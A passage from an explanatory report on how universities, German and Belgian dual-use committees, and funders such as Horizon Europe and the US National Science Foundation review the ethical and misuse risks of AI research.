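Jordan acknowledged that existing committees have developed rigid procedures that take up researchers' time and money, and that some researchers deliberately evade them. Jordan also noted that powerful interests can capture a committee, and that one without money or enforcement powers achieves little. A fixed list of risk groups would make decisions more consistent, but applicants would soon learn which descriptions put a project in group 1. Waeiss and colleagues warn that new regulatory bodies often communicate poorly with existing ones and apply rules unevenly. A trial of a learning algorithm on volunteers could need approval from both the AI committee and the IRB, as well as federal advice.

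No university appears to have set up a committee on this design by 2026.

### What the Ada Lovelace Institute found

The Ada Lovelace Institute worked with the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute to review earlier research, hold workshops in May 2021 with 42 people from public and private research institutions, and interview eight experts. The participants described problems they had seen, so the findings do not show how common each problem is. The workshops also took place before chatbots were widely used.

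Participants said that university ethics boards depend on unpaid volunteers, who often have too little time and know too little about AI. Departmental boards often have no members from other disciplines or from outside the university. They tend to treat AI projects as a matter of data protection, because privacy law gives them specific questions to ask. Boards can also give different answers on similar projects, which is a particular problem for research that spans several universities.

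Most boards review a project only once, before it begins. That suits a medical experiment with a fixed protocol better than a model whose biases and possible uses emerge as researchers build it. The institute also found that boards generally ignore harm done by a project's results.

According to Waeiss and colleagues, the United States is the only country that prohibits ethics boards from considering the downstream consequences of research. British boards have no such ban, but the institute found that they usually lack the capacity or remit to follow how people use research. Removing the American ban would therefore probably not be enough to make IRBs examine harm to society.

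The institute recommended that boards require every researcher to submit a statement of the project's likely good and bad effects on society, including its potential for misuse. Boards would review high-risk projects more than once, for example during data collection and again before publication. In Zurich, a second review might have caught the invented identities, although the committee could not have stopped the experiment. Boards would recruit members from several disciplines and consider the views of people the research might affect. Universities would train reviewers and share difficult cases with each other. The institute and its partners wrote six mock proposals for this purpose.

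Funders could require an impact statement before they award a grant, and conferences and journals could ask for one with each paper. The institute also wanted national bodies such as UK Research and Innovation, the government's main research funder, to develop common principles for AI research. It called for more money to pay reviewers and outside experts. Without that money, requiring impact statements would make the workload problem worse, since the same volunteers would have to read one from every applicant.

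NeurIPS had already tried the conference recommendation in 2020, when it required authors to include a statement about the effects of their work on society. Some researchers objected that the requirement was burdensome and would become a box-ticking exercise. The next year the conference replaced the separate statement with questions in a general checklist, which were less work for authors but also easier to answer without much thought.

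*Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* (2024) suggests that a conference or professional organization could recruit a pool of experts to advise authors on ethics. Its examples of organizations that have done this include Northeastern University, the University of Pittsburgh and the University of Utah. Such a pool would give researchers expertise that their own board may lack, without a new committee, but only researchers who want advice would use it.

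The workshop participants disagreed most about whether a board should be able to reject a project because of its impact statement. Some thought institutions should not decide which research was appropriate based on its possible effects on society, and feared that boards would start policing harm that had not happened. They preferred that a board's review of harm to society be only advisory.

British universities have more legal freedom to make these changes than American ones, but none appears to have adopted the full set of recommendations by 2026. Some of the institute's examples already existed when it wrote, including Stanford's review and a process at the Alan Turing Institute that checks projects at several stages.

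### The case for a separate body

The founders of Stanford's review think it is a mistake to start with IRBs. In *Broadening the Ethical Scope*, Levi, Bernstein and Waeiss (2022) respond to a claim that the existing system of ethics review could be adapted to machine learning in healthcare. They are not convinced that this would be easy, because private companies develop most of these tools and the law requires review only of publicly funded work.

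In 2025 Waeiss and colleagues added the moral argument that researchers are the only people involved in a project from start to finish, and may stop thinking about ethics if they can leave it to a board. Stanford's panel is supposed to make researchers think about ethics themselves. The editorial concedes that such a process is hard to expand and could itself become a checklist. It suggests that universities count ethical conduct toward promotion and that researchers get extra grant money for costly safeguards.

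A body outside federal regulation can also change its rules faster. Stanford's panel has already rewritten its instructions, while the 2017 revision of the Common Rule kept the clause on long-range effects.

But the freedom to adapt Stanford's model has not helped it spread, while at least 21 institutions adopted the framework by Eto and colleagues within about two years. IRBs already had the staff and the legal duty to review those projects, so they needed only a better procedure. Eto and colleagues doubt that Stanford's process would suit institutions with fewer resources, because its repeated exchanges between panel and researchers could delay projects.

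## Dual-use checklists and committees at European universities

Germany has at least 122 committees that advise scientists on how others could misuse their work, as Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert report in *Scientific Freedom and Security Interests in Times of Geopolitical Polarisation* (2024). Several Belgian universities have similar committees. These committees can consider harm to people outside a study because no rule like the American long-range effects clause prevents it. But the German committees mostly wait for researchers to bring them projects, and some universities offer researchers a short checklist to help them decide when to do so.

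### How a checklist works

A dual-use checklist is a set of yes-or-no questions that researchers answer before a project starts, about whether their results could help someone build a weapon, spy on people, attack computer systems or cause biological or chemical harm. A person or committee looks at the project more closely if any answer is yes. Otherwise, the project usually goes ahead without anyone else examining it.

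Universities differ in who sees a researcher's self-assessment. HAW Hamburg, a university of applied sciences, has an *Ethics self-assessment checklist* (2022) that covers research ethics in general. A researcher who answers yes to any of its ten points should apply to the ethics commission. The university recommends keeping the completed form with the project's records, so a researcher who answers no to all ten doesn't need to show it to the commission. The University of Kassel requires researchers to send their self-assessment to the ethics committee's office, according to its *University Ethics Committee* page. The office makes a first evaluation and decides whether a full application is necessary, so it can question a researcher's no answers.

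Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert found at least 30 German institutions that use checklists or guiding questions, though only some of these documents are public. Their subject matter also varies. Traditional ethics committees that have taken on misuse as an extra task still use forms that deal mainly with the welfare of test subjects. Forms in the life sciences concentrate on dangerous organisms. The forms at the Technical University of Darmstadt and the University of Göttingen are partly meant to check projects against a civil clause, a university's commitment to do research only for peaceful ends.

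These differences come partly from the term itself. Riebe, Schmid and Reuter (2024), writing about information technology, note that "dual use" can mean a technology with both civilian and military uses, or one that people can use for good or for harm. The European Union's research forms treat the second meaning separately, as misuse. A voice-cloning project may have no military partner or obvious military purpose, so it could satisfy a civil clause even though fraudsters would want the software.

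### One form, two projects

The Joint Committee on the Handling of Security-Relevant Research is a national advisory body in Germany. The Leopoldina, the national academy of sciences, and the German Research Foundation (DFG), the main public funder of university research, set it up to promote and guide local committees. In 2020 it developed a set of questions that three universities, in Jena, Dresden and Freiberg, have used as a template for their own.

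Researchers answer only three of the checklist's questions. The first is whether their project is likely to produce knowledge, products or technology that third parties could directly misuse to do significant harm to human dignity, life, health, freedom, property, the environment or peaceful coexistence. The second is whether a partner in the project could add to the risk. The third is whether the work might break the law, for example export controls or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons. A yes to any of these suggests that they should consult the committee. If the problem is legal, they should also go to a compliance office.

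The committee then works through seven questions of its own. They cover the aims of the researchers and sponsors, whether the committee has the expertise to judge the project, and whether it knows enough to weigh benefits against risks. The committee checks whether the danger is new or already follows from published work. It estimates how likely misuse is, how much damage it could cause and whether countermeasures exist. It also considers what harm might result if nobody did the research.

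The committee bases its advice on five final questions. It can suggest a different research strategy, an agreement on who may use the results, or changes to the publication. It can also ask to see the project again later, when the risks are easier to judge.

Suppose a computer science group wants to train an AI agent that finds security flaws in widely used software and writes working attack code to prove that each flaw is real. A criminal could use the same agent, so the researchers should answer yes to the first question even if they have no outside partners and break no law. The committee would probably see a strong case for the work, because software makers cannot fix flaws they don't know about. It might advise the group to warn the makers first, publish the method without the attack code, and return to the committee before releasing the agent.

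That advice would not remove the difficulty. At a conference of the Joint Committee in 2023, Sebastian Weydner-Volkmann of Ruhr University Bochum described the difficulty as a dilemma for the whole field of computer security. Researchers need to publish the weaknesses they find, for the science and for their careers, but publishing them also makes attacks possible.

Suppose another group wants to shrink image-recognition models to run on cheap, battery-powered cameras, and tests its method on public photographs of birds for use in conservation. Nobody could directly harm people with a bird detector, the group has no partners and the work is legal. The researchers can reasonably answer no to all three questions, so no committee hears of the project. A few years later, a government could use the published method to put face recognition into every street camera.

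The group's answers fit the form's wording. The word "directly" excludes harm that takes several further steps, and the committee's notes on the questions mention the skills and equipment that a misuser would need. To misuse the bird project, someone would have to collect images of faces, retrain the model and build the cameras. Without the word "directly", the form would flag the project, but also most useful work on making models smaller or faster.

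The word "misused" doesn't cover harm from intended use. The hospital algorithm that underestimated Black patients' needs harmed people when hospitals used it as intended, and its designers could have answered no to all three questions. Stanford's applicants, by contrast, have to consider harm to particular groups whether or not anyone intends it.

The Joint Committee deliberately keeps its definition narrow. Its co-chair Britta Siegmund, a professor of medicine, told Dreyer (2026), in *Militärforschung*, that anyone with enough imagination can see a security risk in all research. The committee therefore settled on direct misuse and significant harm, and Siegmund acknowledged that not much research meets such a strict definition.

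### The German committees

The committees grew out of a dispute over virus research, which Siegmund traces to two papers in 2012 on experiments that give pathogens new and possibly more dangerous properties. The United States stopped funding certain virus research, and Germany debated whether to pass a law. Scientists argued that they should regulate themselves. The Joint Committee first met in 2015 and urged research institutions to set up committees for ethics in security-relevant research, known by the German abbreviation KEF.

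By September 2024, these committees and similar bodies advised more than 300 institutions. Some institutions have their own committee, while others share one, as 15 Bavarian universities do. About a third rely on a single commissioner, who reviews cases on request and brings in experts when necessary. Most have a body that deals primarily with security-relevant research, while just over a third use an ordinary ethics committee that now covers it too.

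Each university decides who sits on its committee. The University of Mannheim's ethics committee adds two members with relevant expertise for security cases, and Leipzig University's ethics board can convene a dual-use subcommittee. The national Joint Committee usually has 12 researchers, at least one of whom covers ethics or law. In October 2024 they included Ulrike von Luxburg, a machine learning theorist at the University of Tübingen. The Joint Committee does not rule on individual projects, but the Leopoldina can appoint a group of experts for a case that a local committee cannot assess.

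No general rule requires German researchers to submit their projects for review. The Joint Committee's model statutes, which institutions adapt to their own circumstances, say that members "should seek advice" before starting a project with significant security-relevant risks. Siegmund said that the responsibility lies with the scientists who lead a project, and that she thinks many of them don't know this.

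A KEF's opinions are advisory. In a preface to the 2024 report, the presidents of the Leopoldina and the DFG wrote that individual researchers remain responsible for deciding whether to pursue a project. In that respect a KEF resembles the Zurich faculty committee whose recommendations the Reddit researchers mostly ignored. Its advice can still influence an employer, because institutions also consult the committees when deciding whether to support a project.

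Four surveys by the Joint Committee found at least 124 cases between 2016 and 2023, or about 15 a year for all of Germany. Stanford's panel has averaged more than 30 a year at a single university. The real German total must be higher, since many institutions did not reply. Only nine of the 124 cases ended in outright negative advice. In the latest survey, 72 of 142 contact persons answered, and their institutions had 59 of the 122 committees. Only 11 committees reported advising on any project in 2022 or 2023, and together they advised on at least 30. The committees took between one week and three months to handle an enquiry.

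Two of those 30 projects came from computer science, seven from biology and six from engineering. The contact persons gave no subject for the other 15. If computer science made up the same share of those, it would account for about four cases in two years. The survey did not count AI projects separately, and some of the engineering projects may have used AI. The figures predate most of the recent growth in AI research, and the Joint Committee has issued a newer report, DFG's *Wissenschaftliche Selbstregulierung und Sicherheitsverantwortung*.

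In 2022 and 2023, the committees advised entirely against two projects. One was an energy research project that the committee considered clearly an arms cooperation. In the other, the Chinese partners were known to work with the Chinese military. A committee also partly discouraged a project on simulation software because it involved a US and Chinese company with close military ties. In all three cases, the committee objected to who was involved or whom the work was for. An AI group that works alone and posts its model online would not raise that concern, even though a hostile army could download the model.

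Committees did look closely at results when the research involved pathogens. They advised some researchers to restrict publication, to use a higher safety level than the state authority required, or to consult the committee again before publishing risky findings from work on potentially pandemic organisms. Biology has an established scale of laboratory safety levels and lists of dangerous agents, so committees can make specific recommendations. Machine learning has no equivalent, which was part of the appeal of Jordan's proposal to copy the biosafety committee.

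According to Siegmund, international cooperation was not originally part of the Joint Committee's job but became a concern after Russia's invasion of Ukraine and Donald Trump's re-election. Twelve contact persons said their committee had discussed such collaborations, and 16 committees had discussed export controls. The two presidents warned against giving the committees too many new tasks and wanted them to focus on the potential misuse of specific results and methods.

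### KU Leuven and its neighbors

KU Leuven, in Belgium, has a committee on dual use, military use and misuse of research. The committee evaluates project proposals that carry any of these risks, according to *Ethics Committee on Dual Use, Military use & Misuse of Research*, a short description by the university's hospital, UZ Leuven. It is also responsible for research that is potentially problematic for human rights.

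This remit suits AI well because it includes human rights. A program that sorts asylum applicants or follows protesters through a city may have no military use, and its owner may be operating it legally. Considering human rights gives a committee a reason to examine such a program, which it could pass if it looked only for weapons and crime.

The hospital's description gives much less detail about procedure. It does not list the committee's members, give the number of cases for AI or any other field, or specify whether the committee can stop a project. KU Leuven's own presentation, *Research Security, Dual Use Research and Human Rights*, describes an integrated policy for managing three risks: research security, dual use, and partners directly involved in serious human rights violations. The third risk again concerns who the partners are.

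Other Belgian universities have published more about how such a committee gets its authority. At the Vrije Universiteit Brussel (VUB), researchers and administrators first assess whether an international collaboration raises human rights or military issues, and seek advice if it does or if they are unsure. Under VUB's *Ethics and International Collaboration Procedure*, the university will not sign contracts or other documents for a project that does not follow the ethics committee's advice. This makes the advice binding in practice, but only for projects that need the university's signature.

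Hasselt University requires researchers who want military funding or collaborate with a military body to go to its ethics committee. The university's *Ethics Committee on Human Rights and Research Security* page gives the example of a researcher who develops a heat-resistant coating and wants military funding. The committee will want to know who the military partner is, whether the coating is on the export control list, whether it has a substantial civilian use, and how the researcher could reduce the risk of misuse. Researchers whose situation isn't on the university's list of situations can still apply.

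This procedure would work well for a drone-vision project that an army paid for. It would be less likely to catch the same software if a doctoral student wrote it with the university's own money, because the student would have to recognize the danger and choose to apply.

The University of Antwerp has had a committee since May 2023 that advises on applications from researchers. It covers possible criminal or terrorist misuse, military applications, foreign interference and human rights. The University of Namur created an advisory dual-use committee in December 2019 whose remit explicitly includes software. Its researchers use a decision tree to judge their own projects and, if necessary, email a form to the office of the vice-rector for research. Neither committee can consider a problem until a researcher suspects one.

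### Computer science departments

After the Linux affair, Michael Oakes wanted the University of Minnesota's computer scientists to oversee their own experiments. Few computer science departments have a public checklist or committee that could serve as a model.

Members of the Department of Informatics at Universität Hamburg can apply to the department's ethics commission if a funder or publisher requires an assessment or if they have identified ethical challenges in their project. According to the university's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, they can use a questionnaire to find out whether approval is advisable, and need not apply if they answer no to every question. The questionnaire covers the potential for military use and for misuse in general, as well as the welfare of test subjects and data protection.

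The rest of the procedure suits experiments on people. Universität Hamburg's *Basic Questionnaire* requires information and consent forms with every application, but a group that trains a model on public data has no participants to inform. Students also need a supervisor's signature. The university offers staff and students an online workshop on the procedure, according to its *Ethics Commission* page.

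Members of a department's own commission would know, for instance, that someone can retrain a bird detector to recognize faces. But they may also share the assumptions of the people they review. Computer scientists who routinely publish their code could easily regard publication as harmless.

Other bodies come close to the departmental model. In a memorandum, the FNWI ethics committee (2018), which serves a Dutch faculty of science, mathematics and informatics, included dual use and unintended use of results among the risks to consider. It also proposed that researchers who had acted carefully should be sure of their employer's help, including legal advice, if an approved experiment led to claims for compensation or damaged a reputation. Siegmund likewise describes the German committees as a protection for scientists. Researchers have more reason to apply for review if they expect support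 after a controversy and not only delay.

The Weizenbaum Institute, a German center for research on digital society, has a committee whose assessments include dual use and abuse, according to its *Research Ethics* page. Universities that would rather train an existing committee can use *Zur forschungsethischen Begutachtung von KI-Forschungsprojekten* (2025), a handbook for university ethics committees that review AI projects, from ZEVEDI, a German center for responsible digitalization. Its introduction describes ethics review as customary for research that involves test subjects, personal or other critical data, or a worrying use of the results. The claim about worrying uses is hard to reconcile with the Joint Committee's survey, in which two computer science projects were known to have reached a committee in two years.

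### Discussion clinics in Edinburgh

A researcher who fills in a form alone learns nothing new from their own answers. The Ethics Advisory Group at the Edinburgh Futures Institute, part of the University of Edinburgh, runs discussion-based clinics for student research. The clinics are part of a wider approach to research ethics, which *It takes a village* (Soppa, Rowa-Dewar and colleagues, 2026) described in November.

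In a discussion, someone else can raise a possibility that the researcher has not considered. A student with the bird-camera project might tick "no" on a form within a minute, but another person could mention that the method would work equally well on faces. The student could then decide what to put in the paper or the software license. A researcher can also explain why a worry is mistaken, as the earth scientist at Stanford did about sea levels.

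Discussing projects takes more of everyone's time than filling out a form, and the time grows with the number of projects. The quality of a discussion depends on who attends, since students with similar training may miss the same things. Careless students could skip a voluntary clinic, a weakness that the founders of Stanford's ethics review saw in drop-in sessions, whereas a department could require every student to complete a form. A department could also combine the two, using the form to decide who has to attend a discussion.

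### What self-screening misses

The main criticism of checklists is that researchers can only report dangers they have thought of. Stanford's first-year results support this, because panelists often raised risks of misuse or harm to particular groups that applicants had left out of their statements. If those applicants had only filled in a yes-or-no form, many would presumably have ticked no and received no further review.

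A checklist may do somewhat better than that comparison suggests, because a specific question about surveillance can remind a researcher of a danger that a blank page would not. But it gives little help with dangers it does not list.

Self-screening also gives researchers a reason to answer no, because at a German university answering yes could mean waiting up to three months and getting advice they don't want. Someone with a paper deadline may honestly decide that misuse would not be "direct" or the harm not "significant." Nobody will notice if most researchers in a department take this view unless someone reads the completed forms.

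The argument for a short form is that it takes little time and can reach every project. A university with thousands of projects could not send them all to a faculty panel like Stanford's, but it could ask every researcher to complete a ten-minute form, then have experts review the few projects where someone answers yes. A checklist that catches only the obvious cases, such as an agent that writes attack code, would still be better than no hazard review.

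This argument holds only if everyone has to complete the form, because a checklist has no effect on researchers who never open it. German researchers mostly decide for themselves whether to approach a committee, and many may not know it exists. In the latest survey, contact persons put their committee's visibility at less than 50% on average, and a quarter put it below 30%. Only half said their institution had information on the subject on a website.

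Universities could make the forms more effective without setting up a full panel. They could attach the checklist to something every project needs, such as a budget code or thesis registration. They could require a sentence explaining each "no", which takes more thought than ticking a box. A committee could also read a random sample of the forms to see how often researchers overlook a serious risk. At a university that receives 1,000 forms a year, checking one in 20 would mean reading 50. Kassel's office already reads the self-assessments it receives, so it would only need to record how often it disagrees with them.

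Better training would address the lack of imagination more directly. The Joint Committee recommends compulsory courses with case studies of misuse in the student's subject, progressing from the bachelor's degree to the doctorate. Technical universities in the Netherlands already require ethics seminars in engineering programs. Weydner-Volkmann said that ethics was rarely part of computer-security training in Germany and proposed compulsory seminars for computing and philosophy students together. In the Joint Committee's survey, 14 of the 72 contact persons knew of teaching at their institution that included the ethics of security-relevant research.

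## Review as a condition of public research money

A checklist has no effect on a project if the researchers never open it, but a public funder can require a completed form with every application, as Stanford's HAI does for its own grants. The European Union does this in Horizon Europe, its research program for 2021 to 2027, with a budget of about €95.5 billion. In the United States, Congress told the National Science Foundation (NSF), a major funder of university research, to make applicants address the risks of their work to society. The NSF asked the public for advice on how to do this only in late August 2024, after its deadline had passed, and it is unclear whether it has changed its instructions since.

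### What the EU AI Act leaves out

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, covers AI products much more than AI research. It exempts systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. It also exempts research, testing and development done before a system goes on the market or into service, except for testing in real-world conditions. A system counts as "on the market" only if it is supplied in the course of a commercial activity, so a university group that posts a model online for free may also escape most of the Act's duties.

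The Act prohibits selling or using a system that infers a person's sexual orientation from biometric data, such as a face image. A European university could still build and test a program like the one in the 2017 face-photograph study as research, provided it did not test it in real-world conditions. Data protection law would govern what the team did with the photographs, but not what a foreign police force might later do with the program. According to the Act's preamble, researchers should follow recognized ethical and professional standards, but the Act creates no body to check that they do. A funder can ask about the dangers of research that the law does not regulate.

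### What applicants must answer

Every applicant to Horizon Europe fills in an Ethics Issues Table, a list of yes-or-no questions on subjects such as human participants, personal data and animals. The European Commission added AI to the list for this program. The current question, reproduced in the Slovak Academy of Sciences' *Ethics Issues table* (2026), is whether the project involves developing, deploying or using AI. An applicant who answers yes to any question must also write an ethics self-assessment. It has two parts, each currently limited to 5,000 characters, according to the University of Ljubljana's *Guide on Ethics Appraisal Procedure in Horizon Europe* (2026), though applicants can add an annex.

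Unlike the German checklists, this question does not depend on researchers suspecting a danger. The group that shrinks image-recognition models for bird cameras would have to answer yes, because it is developing AI. But reviewers learn little about the danger from a yes, especially as more researchers use AI for routine work.

The European Commission's *How to complete your ethics self-assessment* (2021) lists more specific questions for projects that involve AI:

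| Question | What the applicant must explain if the answer is yes |
|---|---|
| Does the project develop, deploy or use AI? | How people will know that they are dealing with AI and what its limits are; how the team will avoid bias and respect fundamental rights; the ethical risks and the measures against them |
| Could the system stigmatize or discriminate against people? | The measures against bias, discrimination and stigma |
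| Does it interact with, replace or influence human decisions? | How people will keep meaningful control over the most important parts of the decision, and how those affected will learn of the AI's role |
| Could it harm society or the environment, through its intended use or "plausible alternative uses"? | Why the project needs this technology; the risks and the measures against them, from the research phase until after deployment |
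| Does it raise other issues, such as deceptive or addictive AI? | How the team will address them and reduce the risks |

Applicants must also have a detailed risk assessment and a plan for reducing the risks, where relevant. In serious or complex cases, those who answer yes to the fourth question need an assessment of the algorithm's impact or of its effects on human rights.

The fourth question goes furthest beyond ordinary ethics review. Street surveillance is a plausible alternative use of the bird-camera method, so the group would have to discuss it. The question also covers harm from intended use, which the German forms leave out. A team that built an algorithm to select patients for extra care would have to consider whether the algorithm could deepen inequality even if nobody misused it.

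Applicants who cannot yet identify the risks may describe how they will look for them later, or explain why they don't need to. This is reasonable for early research, but it also makes it easy for hurried applicants to avoid identifying risks.

The guide is also old for a document about AI. It dates from July 2021 and describes the AI Act as a proposal. It was still the current version in March 2026, when Fernandez-Ranada presented the process at an information event (*Ethics Appraisal Procedure*, 2026). One slide on AI contained only the words "Coming up," so newer guidance may be on its way.

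### Two routes for potential misuse

The European Commission splits potential misuse between a security review and the ethics review. Its *Potential misuse of research* (2021) tells applicants to use a separate Security Issues Table for work that could help criminals or terrorists, or lead to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Other misuse, such as surveillance that restricts civil liberties, belongs in the ethics table. An AI agent that writes code for cyberattacks would therefore go mainly to the security reviewers, and a system for recognizing protesters' faces mainly to the ethics experts.

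To spot possible misuse, applicants consider whether someone could modify the technology to cause harm, whether it could serve unethical purposes, and what would happen if it "ended up in the wrong hands." The Commission also wants them to consider risks that will outlast the project. Under the long-range effects clause, American IRBs should not count such risks.

An applicant who finds a potential for misuse must describe it, explain how the team will prevent or reduce it, and detail the laws that apply. The Commission suggests measures such as working with dummy data, publishing only part of the results, assessing the effects on human rights, or appointing an independent ethics adviser. For AI, it requires "ethics by design," which means building ethical requirements into a system from the start. That can make a system fairer and easier to supervise in its intended use, but it does less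 to prevent misuse by someone who downloads the model and retrains it.

The European Commission's *HE Programme Guide* (2025) describes a security review with up to three steps. Staff at the funding body look at a proposal if the applicant has answered yes to a security question or if the staff notice a problem themselves. Commission staff then decide whether national security experts should examine it, unless the funding call is marked as security-sensitive, in which case the experts always do. The experts can recommend that the team restrict who sees a report, use an invented scenario or change the scope of the work. They can also find a proposal too sensitive to fund.

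This review mainly protects sensitive information. That suits one of the Commission's examples, a study of weaknesses in airport security, but it suits a general AI method less well. Such a method may be dangerous even if it contains no secrets, and thousands of people could reproduce it from the paper.

The Commission's other rules can also discourage caution. Grant holders must use their best efforts to get their results used, and they must normally advertise on a Commission website any results that nobody has used within a year of the project's end. A team that wanted to withhold a model because it was dangerous would be wise to get the Commission's written agreement.

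### Screening and assessment

Ethics experts review a proposal only after it has done well enough in the scientific evaluation to be a candidate for funding. Two experts screen each shortlisted proposal, according to *Ethics in Horizon Europe* (2022), slides the European Commission used to train them. Proposals can skip this screening if qualified staff confirm that they raise no ethics issues, and those that involve human embryos or embryonic stem cells go straight to a fuller assessment.

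The screeners read the whole proposal, so they can notice problems the applicant left out. Under Horizon 2020, the previous program, experts who reviewed a large set of proposals identified about twice as many ethics issues as the applicants had.

The screeners can clear a proposal, clear it on condition that the team appoints an independent adviser or accepts later checks, or send it for assessment if its ethics issues are "serious or complex." A proposal can meet that standard if it could violate fundamental rights or significantly harm the public, if it carries a high risk of misuse with no adequate way to contain it, or if the applicants show a serious lack of awareness of the main problems.

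The training slides give three examples for AI: surveillance that is unnecessary or disproportionate in a democratic society, scoring or profiling people in ways that could violate their dignity or lead to discrimination, and any system that could have significant negative effects on society, including through plausible alternative uses. A proposal to predict sexual orientation from photographs would probably fit the second example and might fit the others.

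At least four outside experts carry out the assessment before anyone signs the grant agreement. They can clear the proposal, ask for more information, or set conditions, known as ethics requirements, which may oblige the team to change its methods, report regularly or set up an ethics board. If the experts cannot write a suitable list of conditions, they send the proposal to a second assessment, which Fernandez-Ranada describes as exceptional. The Commission can refuse funding on ethical grounds only after this second assessment, and the applicant can appeal.

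The most useful figures come from the European Commission's *Ethics in Horizon Europe* (2023), slides for a meeting of national advisers on the program. About 57% of eligible proposals raised at least one ethics issue. Of the projects with signed grant agreements, about 90% had been cleared without conditions and 10% with conditions. The share with detailed requirements was probably lower, because a condition can be as minor as appointing an adviser. The figures cover all ethics issues, so they do not show how often AI or misuse was the reason. They also exclude projects that the Commission refused.

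Under Horizon 2020, even a routine ethics issue normally led to contractual requirements. The Commission now trusts applicants to handle ordinary issues under national and European rules, and reserves its own conditions for the difficult ones. That makes sense for animal experiments, which have their own laws and committees, but AI research without human participants may have no local body to take over the review. The Technical University of Denmark's *Research ethics in Horizon Europe*, for example, explains that Danish ethics committees focus on health research. The university handles AI under its rules on good scientific conduct and data protection, which are not designed to examine what outsiders could do with a published model.

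### Conditions and later checks

A cleared project still has obligations because its self-assessment becomes part of the grant agreement. A promise in the self-assessment to test a model for bias or restrict access to it can therefore become a contractual duty.

When the experts set conditions after an assessment, the team must meet some of them before signing. The rest become "ethics deliverables," documents that the team must submit during the project. An independent adviser may also have to report to the Commission. The team chooses the adviser, who cannot have a close relationship to the project or a stake in its success.

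The Commission can re-examine a project in three ways. In an ethics check, the official in charge of the grant examines the project, sometimes with outside help. An ethics review is a longer examination by up to five external experts, who may visit the site. An ethics audit follows a substantial breach of ethical principles, research integrity or the law. Screeners and assessors can request a check or a review in advance, and Commission officials can start one if an adviser reports a problem or the team begins something unexpected. In severe cases the Commission can reduce or end the grant.

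These powers would have helped with the Zurich experiment on Reddit, in which the researchers added personal profiling without going back to the faculty committee. A Horizon Europe team would have had to tell the Commission about any substantial new ethics issue, and an official could have demanded changes while the experiment was running. But the system depends on the team reporting such issues honestly or on someone else noticing them. The Commission's figures do not include the number of checks, reviews and audits it carries out.

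### What Congress asked of the National Science Foundation

The American counterpart is Section 10343 of the CHIPS and Science Act, which Congress passed in 2022 mainly to support the semiconductor industry and scientific research. It gave the NSF's director 24 months to revise the instructions for grant proposals to require applicants to include ethical and societal considerations where these apply. The director must evaluate these considerations with input from peer reviewers, and factor them into funding decisions as far as the director thinks necessary.

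The law puts a firmer duty on the agency than on applicants. Applicants "may" describe foreseeable risks to society, including ways their research could enable harmful products, and explain how they would reduce those risks. They may also state that no such risks are apparent. Researchers who shrink image-recognition models could say so in good faith. In Europe they would have to provide an explanation because they were developing AI, and two experts would read it if the proposal were shortlisted.

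The 24 months ended on August 9, 2024. The National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the CHIPS and Science Act Section 10343* (2024), published on August 27, asked the public how the agency should carry out the provision. Its seven questions included which kinds of research could cause significant harm, how to weigh risks against benefits, and what difficulties a change to the agency's review process might create. People had until December 13 to respond. The agency already funded research on ethics and responsible technology, but those programs fund people who choose to study the subject and require nothing of an applicant who wants money to train a model.

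Stanford scholars who run or support the ESR sent a detailed answer in November. Every NSF proposal already contains a Broader Impacts statement, in which applicants describe how their work could benefit society. Stanford HAI and the ESR scholars proposed that applicants also describe how the work could do harm. The agency's instructions list examples of benefits, and the scholars suggested adding opposite examples, such as harming people's well-being, shutting marginalized groups out of science or reducing trust in research.

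They also wanted reviewers to answer three explicit questions:

1. Could the project harm society?
2. Does its plan include a way to detect and evaluate harm?
3. Is the team qualified to assess and reduce the effects of its work on society?

Program officers could bring in additional reviewers who understood both the technology and the setting where people would use it. The scholars thought the setting mattered more than the type of technology because expectations about privacy, for instance, differ between a hospital and a school.

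Using a statement that applicants already write would add little work and reach every field the NSF funds, but it would also give applicants a reason not to mention dangers. NSF reviewers judge a proposal's broader impacts along with its scientific merit, so applicants who candidly describe possible misuse could lose out to rivals who mention none. Horizon Europe reduces this problem by separating the ethics review from the scientific score, as HAI did in the ESR's first year. The scholars' second and third questions would help a little, because a team could earn credit for a good plan, but they might also favor large teams that can afford an ethicist.

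Others were more inclined to rely on existing practice. *FASEB Responds to RFI on Implementing CHIPS and Science Act* (Seger, 2024) reports that FASEB, a federation of American biology societies, answered three of the seven questions and highlighted what the National Institutes of Health already does about such risks. That may be enough for biologists, whose work with dangerous organisms already goes to biosafety committees, but most machine-learning researchers have no equivalent committee.

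By late 2026 the agency had marked its request for comments as archived. It had promised only that it would use the comments, at its discretion, to inform future programs and funding. It is unclear whether the agency has since rewritten its instructions for applicants. Section 10343 was still in the US Code in October 2025, so the legal duty did not lapse with the deadline.

### What a funder can and cannot reach

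A large public funder's main advantage is the number of projects it can cover. Horizon Europe attracted 148,884 eligible proposals between 2021 and 2025 and had selected 21,329 of them by January 2026, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission publishes report on Research and Technological Development Activities in 2025* (2026). If the 2023 rate of conditional clearance held throughout, about 2,200 of the selected projects received conditions. Stanford's panel has handled far fewer proposals but gave most of them closer attention than a Horizon screening can.

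A funder can also require review itself. The ESR's founders depended on HAI's willingness to withhold money, while the Commission writes its own conditions and can stop paying. Funding conditions can also exclude whole categories of work. The European Defence Fund, a separate EU program that uses the same self-assessment guide, cannot fund the development of lethal autonomous weapons that strike people without meaningful human control.

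Consistency is harder to judge. Applicants in Lisbon and Helsinki answer the same questions under the same guidance, whereas German universities write their own forms and some have none. But different experts assess the answers, and they can easily disagree about what counts as "serious or complex". The Commission's training slides include a category of borderline cases, in which the outcome depends on how well the applicant has dealt with the problem. An applicant who writes well or has help from a good grants office may pass more easily than a less experienced applicant with a safer project.

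The clearest limit of these conditions, as with Stanford's review, is that they apply only to research the funder pays for. They do not cover company-sponsored work, and much AI research needs no grant. A doctoral student on a university salary could build a program from downloaded photographs on a modest computer. Most Horizon proposals from 2021 to 2025 did not win funding. Applicants had to complete the ethics table, but ethics experts screened only proposals that reached the main or reserve list.

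Research councils and foundations could close some of this gap by adopting the same questions, so that a rejected applicant would face them again at the next funder. Company money would be harder to cover, but a university could make its signature on a sponsorship contract conditional on the same review, as the Vrije Universiteit Brussel does with international projects.

Timing also limits review, because reviewers read a proposal before there are any results, and an AI model can turn out to have abilities that its developers did not plan. Horizon Europe's later checks address this best among the funding schemes, but the Commission does not carry them out on every project, and it has less leverage after the final payment, when a team could still release its most capable model.

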